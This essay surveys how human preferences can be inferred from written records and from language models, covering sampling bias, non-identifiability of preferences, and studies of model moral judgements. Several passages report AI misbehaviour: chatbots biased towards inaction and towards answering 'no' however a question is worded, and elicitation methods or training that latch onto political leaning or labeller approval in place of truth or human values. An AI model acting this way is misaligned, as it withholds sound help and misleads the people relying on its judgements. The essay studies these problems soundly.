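Weighting by writing rates works if the rates are right, but the right rates are hard to find. A researcher could borrow them from a study like Karaman's, in which hotel guests who gave a 1 were about 2.4 times as likely to write unprompted as guests who gave a 10. But in the example of the movers, dissatisfied people are ten times as likely to write as satisfied ones. Applying the hotel figure to the 38 posts would give an estimate that about 32 per cent of the movers were unhappy, which is better than 53 per cent but still about three times the true figure. Writing rates for hotel stays may be a poor guide to writing rates for job offers, which few people have measured.

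Post-stratification reweights a sample so that each group, such as the young or the old, counts in proportion to its share of the population. Suppose 80 per cent of a forum's users are under 30, compared with 25 per cent of the population. On the forum, 60 per cent of users under 30 and 30 per cent of older users say they would move for a better job. The forum's overall figure is 54 per cent, but weighting the groups by their population shares gives 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 30, or 37.5 per cent.

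The population shares come from a census, so this method does not require knowing how often each age group writes. It works only if old people on the forum resemble old people elsewhere. If older people who use forums are unusually willing to move, and only 20 per cent of other older people would move, the true figure is close to 30 per cent. The method also does not help when people write because of how they feel. If old and young movers are equally likely to be dissatisfied, and dissatisfied people of both ages write ten times as often, adjusting for age leaves the share of complaints at 53 per cent.

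A more ambitious method is to model the decision to write. Karaman used the economist James Heckman's version, which has one equation for whether a person writes and another for what they do if they write. It allows for hidden traits that affect both. A talkative guest, for instance, might be more likely both to post a review and to exaggerate in it. In Karaman's data, the estimated correlation between the hidden influences in the two equations was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

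This method needs information about people who didn't write, and preferably something that changes whether people write without changing what they experienced. The hotel group's invitations are a good example, because the group chose guests at random after they had left. A forum could similarly invite a random sample of readers who don't post to describe a recent decision. Their answers would be elicited, with the drawbacks of any survey, but would show how far people who post unprompted differ from those who only read.

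None of these corrections can help with a group that leaves no text. If no one over 80 has posted about moving to another city, the researcher has no accounts from that group to weight, and has to either assume that people over 80 resemble some other group or ask them directly.

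## Why the evidence does not fix preferences by itself

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that a program able to predict what anyone would do in any situation still couldn't infer what they wanted. This would hold even if the program had learned from written records of everything that everyone alive had ever done.

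The claim that the evidence does not fix preferences by itself is about identification, meaning whether even unlimited data could single out one answer. This is a strong claim, because more data usually reduces uncertainty.

### One refusal, four explanations

The argument starts by dividing a person into two parts. One is what she wants, which Armstrong and Mindermann write as a reward function, R, a rule that gives every action in every situation a number. The other is how she turns her wants into actions, including all her mistakes and bad habits. They call this the planner, p. Together the two produce her policy, π, which is what she would do in each situation:

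p(R) = π

The noisy-rational model is a simple planner of this sort. With a utility of 1 for staying near her father, 0 for the job and b at 1, it gave the woman a 73 per cent chance of staying. Suppose instead that she would rather have the job, so the utilities are swapped, and that b is −1, which means she tends to choose whatever she likes less. The probability that she stays is again 73 per cent. The formula multiplies b by the difference between the utilities, so reversing the sign of both changes nothing, and the same would be true of every other choice she made. The usual model avoids this by requiring b to be zero or more, which is sensible, but the modeller assumed it rather than inferring it from what the woman did.

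The next step generalises the trick. For any behaviour and any preferences at all, some planner leads from the preferences to the behaviour. The proof takes one line: imagine a planner that ignores what the person wants and produces that behaviour regardless. So each of these accounts predicts everything the woman does equally well:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Her father nearby, more than the money | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
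| The money, more than her father nearby | She thwarts herself as reliably as the sensible woman gets her way |
| Nothing | From fixed habits that happen to produce all her actions |
| To do whatever she does at each moment | Perfectly |

Nobody would believe the last three, but her behaviour fits them as well as it fits the first.

Some gaps of this kind are harmless. For example, doubling all her utilities changes none of her rankings. Others close as evidence comes in, because a woman who has never had a job offer may get one next year. This gap remains because the four accounts agree about every situation, including those that haven't arisen.

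A machine that tried to help her anyway could do badly. Suppose that the right help is worth 1 to her and the wrong help −1. If the machine helps her stay when she wants to go, the result is 2 worse for her than it could have been. If it tosses a coin, the result is 1 worse on average, whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that a machine in this position can't guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

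### Why the simplest account need not be the right one

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they usually favour the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

Suppose the shortest program that predicts everything the woman does is a million characters long. Any correct account of her wants and her planner also predicts everything she does, so it can't be much shorter. The account on which she wants nothing needs only that program and a few characters to say she wants nothing, so it is about as short as any account can be.

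The believable account is probably longer, because it has to specify how much of her behaviour is error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that treats this as a bias has to include its size in both cases. If she wants nothing, she makes no errors, so that account can leave all of this out. The program also can't identify the errors from her behaviour alone, because people disagree about what counts as one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and in which people's judgements of their own values varied with the order of the questions.

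This is the weakest step in the argument, and the paper calls it a conjecture. A very complicated account can still be the shortest one available. If people work by wanting things and making imperfect plans to get them, describing those wants and plans may be the most economical way to predict what they do. The argument also threatens to prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and a starting state. Somebody could always propose a single law that lists everything that happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no use in physics.

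But the objection doesn't rule out the account in which the woman thwarts herself. That account differs from the sensible one only by two minus signs, so they are almost the same length. Which one is slightly shorter depends on whether it takes less code in the programming language to pick the largest number or the smallest. Someone who recorded costs instead of benefits would write the same program with the signs reversed.

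In a later forum post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong concludes that having preferences is an interpretation people instinctively apply to one another, not a fact about a person. He writes that a machine with all the world's video feeds and all of Wikipedia could decide that humans are fully rational without being wrong.

A user called Veedrac objected that preferring a happy life to one of pure agony is a fact, whatever numbers anyone attaches to it. Temperature scales can run in either direction (Anders Celsius originally had water boil at 0 and freeze at 100), but some things are still hotter than others. Veedrac seems right about agony, but Celsius could tell which end of his scale was hot by touching the water. A program that has only behaviour to go on has no such check, so it needs another source to tell which outcomes are preferred.

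### Explanations are behaviour too

The obvious source is what people say. The woman writes that she wanted to stay near her dad, and if she had wanted the money and acted against that wish, she would surely have written something else.

The post doesn't settle whether she wanted the job, because writing it is also something she did. A woman who always defeats her own aims could want the job and want the forum to know it, yet write exactly what the sensible woman wrote. Adding text to the data gives us more behaviour to explain, but the same four explanations still fit.

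To get any further, a reader has to assume something, for example that people who explain their choices are usually sincere and know what they are talking about. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning a premise about which behaviour reflects what a person wants and which is error. Watching the woman for longer could not confirm it, because the competing explanations of her behaviour make the same predictions.

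An invented poker hand in the paper's appendix shows the effect of such an assumption. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing as if he holds that pair. She decides to see his cards. Perhaps she wants to win money and is relying on the odds, or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and is relying on his confident manner. If Alice were a computer program, somebody could read her code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, but they would have to trust that a variable named after that behaviour really referred to it. Likewise, if Alice later wrote that she had been hoping to lose, her statement would settle the matter only if the reader trusted that it described what she had wanted.

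This problem is easy to overstate. People constantly judge what others want and mostly agree, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must already share many normative assumptions. They say their result is no reason for despair. The modest assumption that people are usually sincere is enough to rule out the interpretation in which the woman defeats herself in everything.

More evidence helps less with cases about which sensible people disagree. If a woman stayed because she would have felt guilty about leaving her father, some readers would say the guilt was part of how much she cared about him, while others would say it stopped her from doing what she wanted. She may not know herself, and ten thousand more accounts of similar choices wouldn't settle the question.

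### Regret, answers and emotions

Armstrong tried out several normative assumptions in forum posts. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, he considers assuming that people's expressions of regret are accurate. In his example, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. The recipient says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the iPhone. If what he says is accurate, he prefers the sword.

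Even then, he might want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail at the lie every time. So Armstrong lets him influence which gift he gets. If he tries for the sword and then says he is pleased with it, the simplest explanation is that he is good at both getting what he wants and saying so. He could still be competent with gifts and incompetent with words, but that explanation requires a more complicated planner and becomes less plausible as the experiment is repeated in different forms. Simplicity alone could not identify his preferences, but it helps once a single assumption has fixed whether his words count for or against a preference.

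The post also contains the best objection to its own proposal, which is that the accuracy of stated regret depends on context. For example, the person may be talking to a formal but beloved relative who has just given them the present, as the man who thanked his aunt for the jumper was. A rule that listed all such exceptions would be long, and the longer it got, the weaker the case for choosing it on grounds of simplicity. A commenter added that some people might regret every choice they make, in which case their regret would not be evidence of their preferences. People can also regret a choice that they would make again, as the two brothers with lottery tickets did.

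*Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017) explains why a machine shouldn't just ask people what they want. People sometimes lie and have biases, so someone would have to label the unreliable answers. But those labels are also people's answers, and a person who says "I am not racist" is unlikely to become more reliable by adding that the statement is true. If other people label the answers, the machine uses their biases to correct that person's.

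Armstrong examines how people decide what counts as a bias by comparing three versions of an experiment in which people offer more for the same product. In the first, they offer more after hearing a high random number. In the second, they offer more because the seller has complimented them instead of insulting them. In the third, the seller does this in public. He calls the first a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second something in between. The difference lies in what people think should matter to a buyer, and nobody sees themselves as someone who cares about random numbers.

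He proposes teaching a machine to recognise the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves before it interprets their answers. The machine would then read the woman's remark about her dad as part of a story about being a good daughter, and give it more weight than a passing preference for window seats. He admits that this still depends on human answers, that the stories contradict one another, and that different cultures would resolve the contradictions differently. A commenter pointed out that somebody might simply enjoy paying more after hearing a high number. A machine could rule out this absurd-seeming preference only if it had an account of the sorts of things people care about, which is more or less what it was trying to learn.

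### The donut on the way to the café

Another response is to accept that some assumption is necessary and write down a realistic one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for having false beliefs and giving in to temptation, two common human failings.

Hyperbolic discounting is one way to model temptation. In its simplest form, a person values a reward that comes after a delay of d at 1/(1 + d) of its full worth. If d is in days, $100 today is worth $100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth only $55, so she takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 to her now and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

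In their main example, Alice is looking for lunch on a small grid of streets. She takes the shortest route to the Vegetarian Cafe, but just before she gets there, she comes to a Donut Store and goes in. She could have gone to another branch nearer to where she started if she had wanted a donut all along, and she should have kept walking if she wanted the cafe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donut is worth 6 to her and the café 14, and that each step is one unit of delay:

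| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the second donut shop's door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer Donut Store | 3 | 1.5 | – |
| Second Donut Store | 4 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Café, short route | 6 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Café, long route | 8 | 1.6 | – |

Alice starts for the café because 2.0 is the highest value in the third column, and she doesn't foresee that the donut will look better from the shop door. Evans and colleagues call such a person naive. Beth has the same preferences but foresees that the short route would end in a donut, worth only 1.2 from where she stands, so she takes the long route, which has no donut shops. A program that assumed people make only random errors would have to treat Alice's donut as one, and it might conclude that Beth likes walking.

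The researchers' program uses Bayes' rule to infer the preferences, beliefs, degree of impatience and level of random error that would explain a route. From Alice's route it infers that she either chooses almost at random or is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than donuts, but not so much more that she could have resisted the donuts. When the program isn't given a person's beliefs, it has to consider more explanations. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, for example, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

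They compared the program with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people saw these routes after two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. These participants rated highest the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. In another, 71 people saw one of the routes without any background and explained it in their own words. They mentioned ignorance and plain preference more often than temptation. One wrote that the walker "did not know there was a closer location". The program ranked the explanations in roughly the same way.

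In the last experiment, 50 people saw somebody go to the Donut Store twice and take the long route to the café once. The program calculated a 59 per cent probability that this person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants thought so too. Evans and colleagues report this as a majority, but their margin of error was seven points, so it could easily have been an even split. The result still suggests that people don't just count choices, since the count was two to one for donuts.

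None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann, because the program leaves out the possibility that a walker hates whatever she heads for. It also assumes that her real preference is the one she would have without the discounting, but someone else might say that she likes donuts and makes virtuous plans. And its conclusion about Alice was right only in the sense that other people agreed with it. The researchers want a better standard.

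Text would have made the problem much easier. A person can state in one line what the program had to infer from a map: "I was going to have a salad, but I walked past the donut place." This helps only if the reader believes it.

### Choices with reasons attached

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used choices and written reasons together in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*. Both were elicited in a 2020 survey about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. In the survey, 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policies, such as letting residents generate their own energy, and 876 of them gave a written reason for at least one choice. Annotators had marked which values each reason mentioned, and the researchers kept the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

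One method can rank a person's values from their choices alone or from their reasons alone. For choices, it uses a table of which values are relevant to which policies, and scores each value by adding up the points the person gave to the policies it is relevant to. For reasons, it counts how often the person mentions each value.

People's choices and their stated reasons can suggest different preferences. Suppose a resident gives 40 points to a policy of residents generating their own energy and spreads the other 60 over other policies. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every policy, so it scores 100, while cooperation scores 80. But the only reason she gives for the 40 points is that neighbours should work together. The method assumes that cost had nothing to do with that choice and subtracts the 40 points from the score for cost-effectiveness. That score falls to 60, so cooperation now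 ranks higher.

Liscio and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding. They would expect the resident to mention the costs if she had weighed them. This is another normative assumption, and it is more debatable than assuming sincerity, because people also leave out reasons that seem too obvious to write down.

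The full method also compares the reasons a person gives for different policies and uses them to break ties. Two evaluators who knew the survey read people's points and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. The full method matched their shared judgements 2.64 times as often as a method based on choices alone.

The full method did much better than ranking by choices alone, but that was a weak baseline. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so ranking by choices alone put it first or tied for first for everybody. Reasons alone did nearly as well as the full method, so the points added little. The two evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, which suggests that even with reasons attached, a reader often can't tell what a person prefers.

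Liscio and colleagues also suggest asking people about conflicts between their choices and their reasons, since the program may have misread a reason or the person may really be inconsistent. They simulated this by correcting the program's reading of the people whose choices and reasons differed most. Selecting people this way worked no better than picking them at random, partly because those selected had often written very little. Nobody asked the residents whether their rankings were right, which the researchers acknowledge would have been the best test.

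### Reasons made up afterwards

A method that trusts people's stated reasons over their choices is unreliable if people don't know their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to favour the pair furthest to the right, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nearly all of them denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, by thinking of a plausible cause.

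The woman may have done the same. Perhaps she stayed because she was afraid of moving, and settled on her father as the reason when she looked for an explanation to give her sister.

One answer is that the shoppers' stockings were identical, so something trivial was bound to decide the choice. The woman gave up 20,000 a year, and real preferences can play a larger part in a decision like that. Another answer is that a false explanation of a choice can still accurately describe what a person likes. The shoppers were wrong about why they picked the right-hand pair, but they probably did prefer good stockings to bad ones, and would have shown it if the pairs had differed in quality.

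This second answer works less well when the stated reason sounds respectable. Caring for a father is a more admirable reason than fear, so people will give it more often than it is true. A reader could check what the woman wrote before she had anything to justify. Her explanation would be easier to believe if she had been posting about her father's health for a year before the offer than if she first mentioned him in the post about the job.

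### Preferences that aren't there yet

Everything so far assumes that the woman has a definite preference to discover. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often don't. They may have no ranking of two very different goods, their preferences change, and they often work out their preferences from their values only when they have to decide.

Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. If the woman were exactly indifferent between her father and the job, another 500 a year would settle the choice. If she can't compare them, another 500 would still leave her unable to choose. A utility function can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Liscio and colleagues recognise the problem but rank all five values for everybody as a first step.

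A program could instead record only the comparisons it has evidence for. It might record that the woman prefers more money to less, and a healthy father to a sick one, but not how much money she would give up for her father's health.

Changing preferences are harder to deal with. If she had moved, she might have come to love the other city within a year and been glad she went. As with regrets that grow or fade over the years, a program would need another normative assumption to decide which of her views should count.

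Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected could agree on, rather than satisfy preferences. A good careers adviser, for instance, doesn't need a complete ranking of a client's possible lives. This seems right, but the adviser still has to know that the client has a father and would mind leaving him. Written accounts are a good source of such details, even when the person hasn't reached a conclusion.

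Many people who ask r/Advice what to do probably ask because they can't rank their options, so a program that reported a ranking for one of them would be reporting preferences the person didn't have.

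## Language models as summaries of the written record

Companies have trained language models on much of the public web, which must contain thousands of accounts of people refusing jobs. Nobody could read every such account, but researchers can question a model instead of collecting them. A model is an unusual summary because it has no list of its sources, so nobody can look up which accounts influenced an answer.

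The model is trained to predict the next word. It gives a probability to each word that might come next, then training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next word more probable. The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word. In the woman's reason for refusing the job, the word after "I wanted to stay near my" is "dad". A model that gives "dad" a probability of 2 per cent gets a penalty of 3.9. A model that has learned what people turn down money for might give it 20 per cent, for a penalty of 1.6.

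The woman then reports her sister's remark. To predict the remark well, the model has to anticipate how relatives react when somebody refuses a good salary. So training favours models that track what people want and how others respond, although nobody has labelled any preferences.

The model learns what people write about their wants, which may differ from what they want. It can predict that a man will thank his aunt for a jumper without any information about whether he wanted one. If dissatisfied people write most of the posts about moving to another city, a model that predicts those posts well will also predict that most people who move are dissatisfied.

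### Before and after the ratings

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Companies turn it into a chatbot by training it further on elicited data, such as example answers that people wrote for the purpose and ratings of its replies. If the chatbot's reply supports the woman's decision, that support may come from millions of web pages, from a few thousand paid raters, or from the instructions those raters followed. The best way to find out is to ask the model the same question before and after the extra training.

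Shibani Santurkar and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2023, using questions from American opinion surveys. Models trained on human feedback answered more like liberal, educated and well-off Americans than base models did.

In 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that chatbots had a stronger bias towards inaction in moral dilemmas than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might answer "no" when someone asks whether to take a job, and "no" again when she asks whether to turn it down. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without chatbot training and concluded that the training had probably caused the biases, which someone testing only the chatbots might have attributed to the written record.

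Chatbots from different companies also give different verdicts. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested three of them on 1,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole that had divided commenters. In one pairing, before the models received each other's answers, GPT-4.1 answered that the poster was not at fault in 78.8 per cent of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 55.6 per cent. The companies probably trained on much of the same web text, so later training may explain much of the gap. Outsiders can't check, because neither company has released its base model.

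### Reading the odds

A base model is hard to question directly. If a researcher asks whether the woman did wrong, it may continue with another question, as a web page might. The researcher can instead compare the probabilities of two continuations. Suppose that after her post the model gives "I would do it again" a probability of 0.6 per cent and "I wish I had gone" 0.2 per cent. The first then has 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent, of their combined probability.

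This has the same form as the noisy-rational model, with the logarithm of each probability in place of b times the utility. But the logarithms are not themselves utilities. A sentence can be probable because it is short or a cliché, or because people who feel that way are more likely to write.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) took some precautions when using this method on chatbots. For questions with two possible actions, they added up the probabilities of different ways of typing the same answer, and averaged over both orders of the options. They then put short, irrelevant stories before the questions, some pleasant and some unpleasant, such as one about a foul smell. On 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the unpleasant stories made a small Google model, Gemma 3, 7.1 percentage points more likely to blame everyone involved.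 The stories had no clear effect on GPT-4.1, which is much larger. The effect on small models is still a warning, because the smell was irrelevant to the people being judged.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found a way to get judgements out of a base model without giving it any correct answers. Their method starts with a set of claims, such as that one chatbot reply is more helpful and harmless than another. It then searches for "true" and "false" labels that are easy to predict from one another. The score for a set of labelled claims, D, is:

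U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other claims and labels) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. P is the probability the base model assigns to that label given all the other labelled claims, and the sum runs over every claim. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true. The weight α starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. The probabilities in this table are invented:

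| Labels, in order | Probability of each label given the others | Contradictions counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | 0 | −321.9 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the first row fit the ordinary meaning of "harmless", and they easily beat the mixture in the third. But labelling everything true does better still. The formula counts each of the two contradictions twice, once in each direction, and the penalty is still too small to matter. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score did leave many contradictions, so their search also repairs them as it goes:

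1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another claim, and give it whichever label the model finds more probable after reading the labelled ones.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair that scores best.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in the score and T is a number that shrinks as the search goes on.

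The last step stops the search from settling too early on a mediocre set of labels. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of being kept at the first iteration and about a 2 per cent chance at the thousandth. The search can also revisit claims it has already labelled. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

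Wen and colleagues then trained the base model on the labels it had produced. On a test of common misconceptions, it was right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 92.0 per cent after training on the correct answers. In a test more relevant here, the model judged which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless, and the standard was the majority view of four people. It scored 68.0 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent when the researchers trained it on individual people's ratings instead. Both scores are low and the gap is small, but the first required no human ratings for training.

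They also used the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average, it did as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher for chat and safety and lower for mathematics and code. Another of the company's programs did the grading, so the result doesn't show that users would have liked the two assistants equally.

### What the search can't find

Wen and colleagues designed one test to make their method fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. The method did no better than guessing. It could not detect this person's taste, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

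The method therefore recovers something like Russell's general prior about human preferences, but does not determine what any particular person wants. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalizes this by treating the pretrained model as the prior, and proves that such methods succeed when the prior approximates the process that produced the data well. If the written record is biased, the labels can be perfectly coherent and still share its bias.

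A search for coherent labels can also find labels that answer the wrong question. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used several related methods to label political statements as true or false. Nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. When the researchers mixed sums with political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the sums. A program that used these methods to learn preferences could report a firm answer where people disagree.

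Canavan and colleagues tested a related method that takes less compute instead of Wen's full algorithm. In this method, a model labels the examples repeatedly, each time after reading some of its previous labels. They report that Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, had found these labels about as accurate as those from Wen's algorithm.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied Wen's algorithm to moral claims, such as that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. When asked directly, base models did worse than chatbots. With the algorithm, all four base models correctly labelled at least 81 per cent of a sample of everyday judgements and outperformed the chatbots. So a base model may answer poorly only because it misinterpreted the task.

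The search helped less with comparing outcomes, which is closer to inferring a preference than judging whether an act is wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, improved from 65 to 86 per cent on judging whether an act was clearly wrong, but only from 52 to 60 per cent on judging which of two experiences was more pleasant. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

Alizadeh and colleagues also report that the search cut "social bias" errors to 4.1 per cent, from 11.97 per cent for base models and 9.85 per cent for chatbots. Some of these errors are debatable, because the test counts denying that a group has a certain right today as biased, even in countries where the denial may be accurate. All the models did better when the claim was that people should have the right.

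### Matching a divided forum

A single answer can't show how far people disagree, so *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compares distributions of judgements. The researchers asked a model about each r/AmItheAsshole post once for every commenter who had judged it. They then compared the share of the model's answers that found the poster's behaviour acceptable with the share of commenters who did. The final dataset had 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements.

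GPT models differed from the commenters by 0.25 on average, where 0 is a perfect match, and a mixed panel of models differed by 0.22. These results are poor because the researchers had chosen dilemmas spread evenly between near-unanimity and an even split, so a program that tossed a coin for every judgement would also differ by about 0.25. It would be far off on the clear cases and almost exactly right on the divided ones. The models, by contrast, did well when nearly all commenters agreed, but on the most divided posts the GPT models were off by about 0.34, because they often kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable".

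The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Ten values accounted for 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions, while the commenters' ten most common values accounted for 35.2 per cent of theirs. Autonomy made up 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of the commenters'. These models would probably have told the woman that the choice was hers, and might have said less about her father.

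When the researchers gave the models values to consider, sampled from those commenters cite on each topic, the average difference fell to 0.08. But these commenters were in the same dataset, so the models received information about the people they were supposed to match.

Another approach is to have the model answer as a particular person. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real respondents to American election surveys, and its answers reproduced many of the differences between groups. However, Santurkar and colleagues found that telling a model which group to speak for left much of the mismatch between its answers and the group's. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) gave a model far more detail, using two-hour interviews with about a thousand Americans. The model matched participants' survey answers nearly as well as the participants matched their own answers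 two weeks later.

A person's age and gender seem to help much less. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, models told to answer as forum members of a given age and gender differed from the commenters by 0.29, slightly worse than GPT models with no such instruction. The difference was 0.27 when political leaning was added and all three traits were inferred from people's posting histories. This makes sense if two 34-year-old women can disagree about a daughter's duty to her father. An interview might reveal what each of them thinks.

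### The same story told differently

If a model's verdict summarises what people think of a situation, it shouldn't change when somebody retells the same events. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. They had one model rewrite each post in 11 ways and four others judge the results, which produced 129,156 verdicts. On a smaller sample, they also changed how they asked for the verdict:

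| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A hint about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model explains before it judges | 22.8% |
| The instructions move to a separate message | 22.5% |
| No instruction to judge at all | 55.0% |

On 8.3 per cent of posts, a model gave differing answers to three identical requests. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits have no effect beyond this noise. That is slightly generous, since three answers give more chances for a difference than one does. Changing the viewpoint, however, clearly affected the answers.

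Some of the other changes may be reasonable. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea that might make her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. A human reader might also think less of a man who felt so sure of himself.

The effect of removing the instruction to judge is harder to defend. In the baseline sample, the share of verdicts that blamed only the poster fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent, and the models mostly offered support and practical advice. Another program had to infer a verdict from that advice, so its errors may explain some of the change. Even so, a researcher who wanted to know what "the model" thinks of the woman's decision might get a different answer by requesting a verdict than by only showing it her post.

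Verdicts that somebody else was to blame changed least often after rewriting, in 8.9 per cent of cases. Verdicts that nobody was to blame changed most often, but the paper gives the rate as 54.0 per cent in one place and 30.2 per cent in another. Four models that reason at length before answering also changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts in the smaller sample. All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may be more consistent. The study had no human readers, so it can't show whether people would have changed their verdicts less often.

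### Remembering the verdict

If a forum post and its replies were in a model's training data, the model can recall the verdict instead of inferring it. Suppose it recalls the verdicts on 30 per cent of the test posts and infers 60 per cent of the others correctly. It will score 72 per cent on the test (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6), but only 60 per cent on new posts.

The simplest precaution is to use posts written after the model's training data ends. Both of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's studies did this, using posts from January to March 2025. This prevents recall of the exact post, but the forum gets so many similar quarrels that a model may still match a new post to a familiar type and reproduce the forum's usual vote.

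*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* goes further. Its researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post without the forum's usual language, then asked it three times whether the result came from r/AmItheAsshole. They kept only the 7.2 per cent of posts that it never recognised. But a model could still have memorised the verdict on a post without recognising the forum, and posts that sound so unlike the forum may be unusual in other ways.

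Wen and colleagues could not inspect the text Meta used to train its models, but they point out that the models did little better than chance when asked the test questions directly. This is weak evidence against contamination, because a search that brings out hidden knowledge might also bring out hidden memories of the test data. Their Claude experiment is better evidence, since they say its training examples were not in the text the base model had learned from. Contamination is more likely to have affected Alizadeh and colleagues' results, because other researchers had published both sets of moral judgements before companies trained the models, and one set includes posts from r/AmItheAsshole.

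### Does it help to know what people want?

In a forum post called *Alignment by Default* (2020), John Wentworth suggested that a good enough predictor might solve much of the problem of making an AI system safe. Human values affect so much of what people do and write that a program could hardly predict people well without some internal concept of those values. A child who can already tell trees from lamp posts needs only an example or two to learn the word "tree". In the same way, a little more training might be enough to point a system at a concept it already has, even if some of the training labels were wrong.

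Wen and colleagues' results fit this picture fairly well, since a search that started from a handful of random labels ended near the right answers. But Wentworth thought the plan was more likely to fail than to work. He worried, among other things, that training would point the system at something close to human values but not the same, such as whatever the labelers approve of. The programs that were meant to sort statements by truth but sorted them by politics made a small mistake of this kind.

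Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 had already solved a problem that once looked very hard, which was to score outcomes as a sensible person would. People who worried about AI used to imagine machines that took requests as literally as in the story of King Midas, partly because nobody could write a function to do this scoring. Anyone can now ask GPT-4 how good an outcome is, and Barnett thought its answers were about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He argued that finding such a function had been a large part of the difficulty of aligning AI, and that having one so early should make people more optimistic. He did not claim that a system that judged outcomes well would also pursue good ones.

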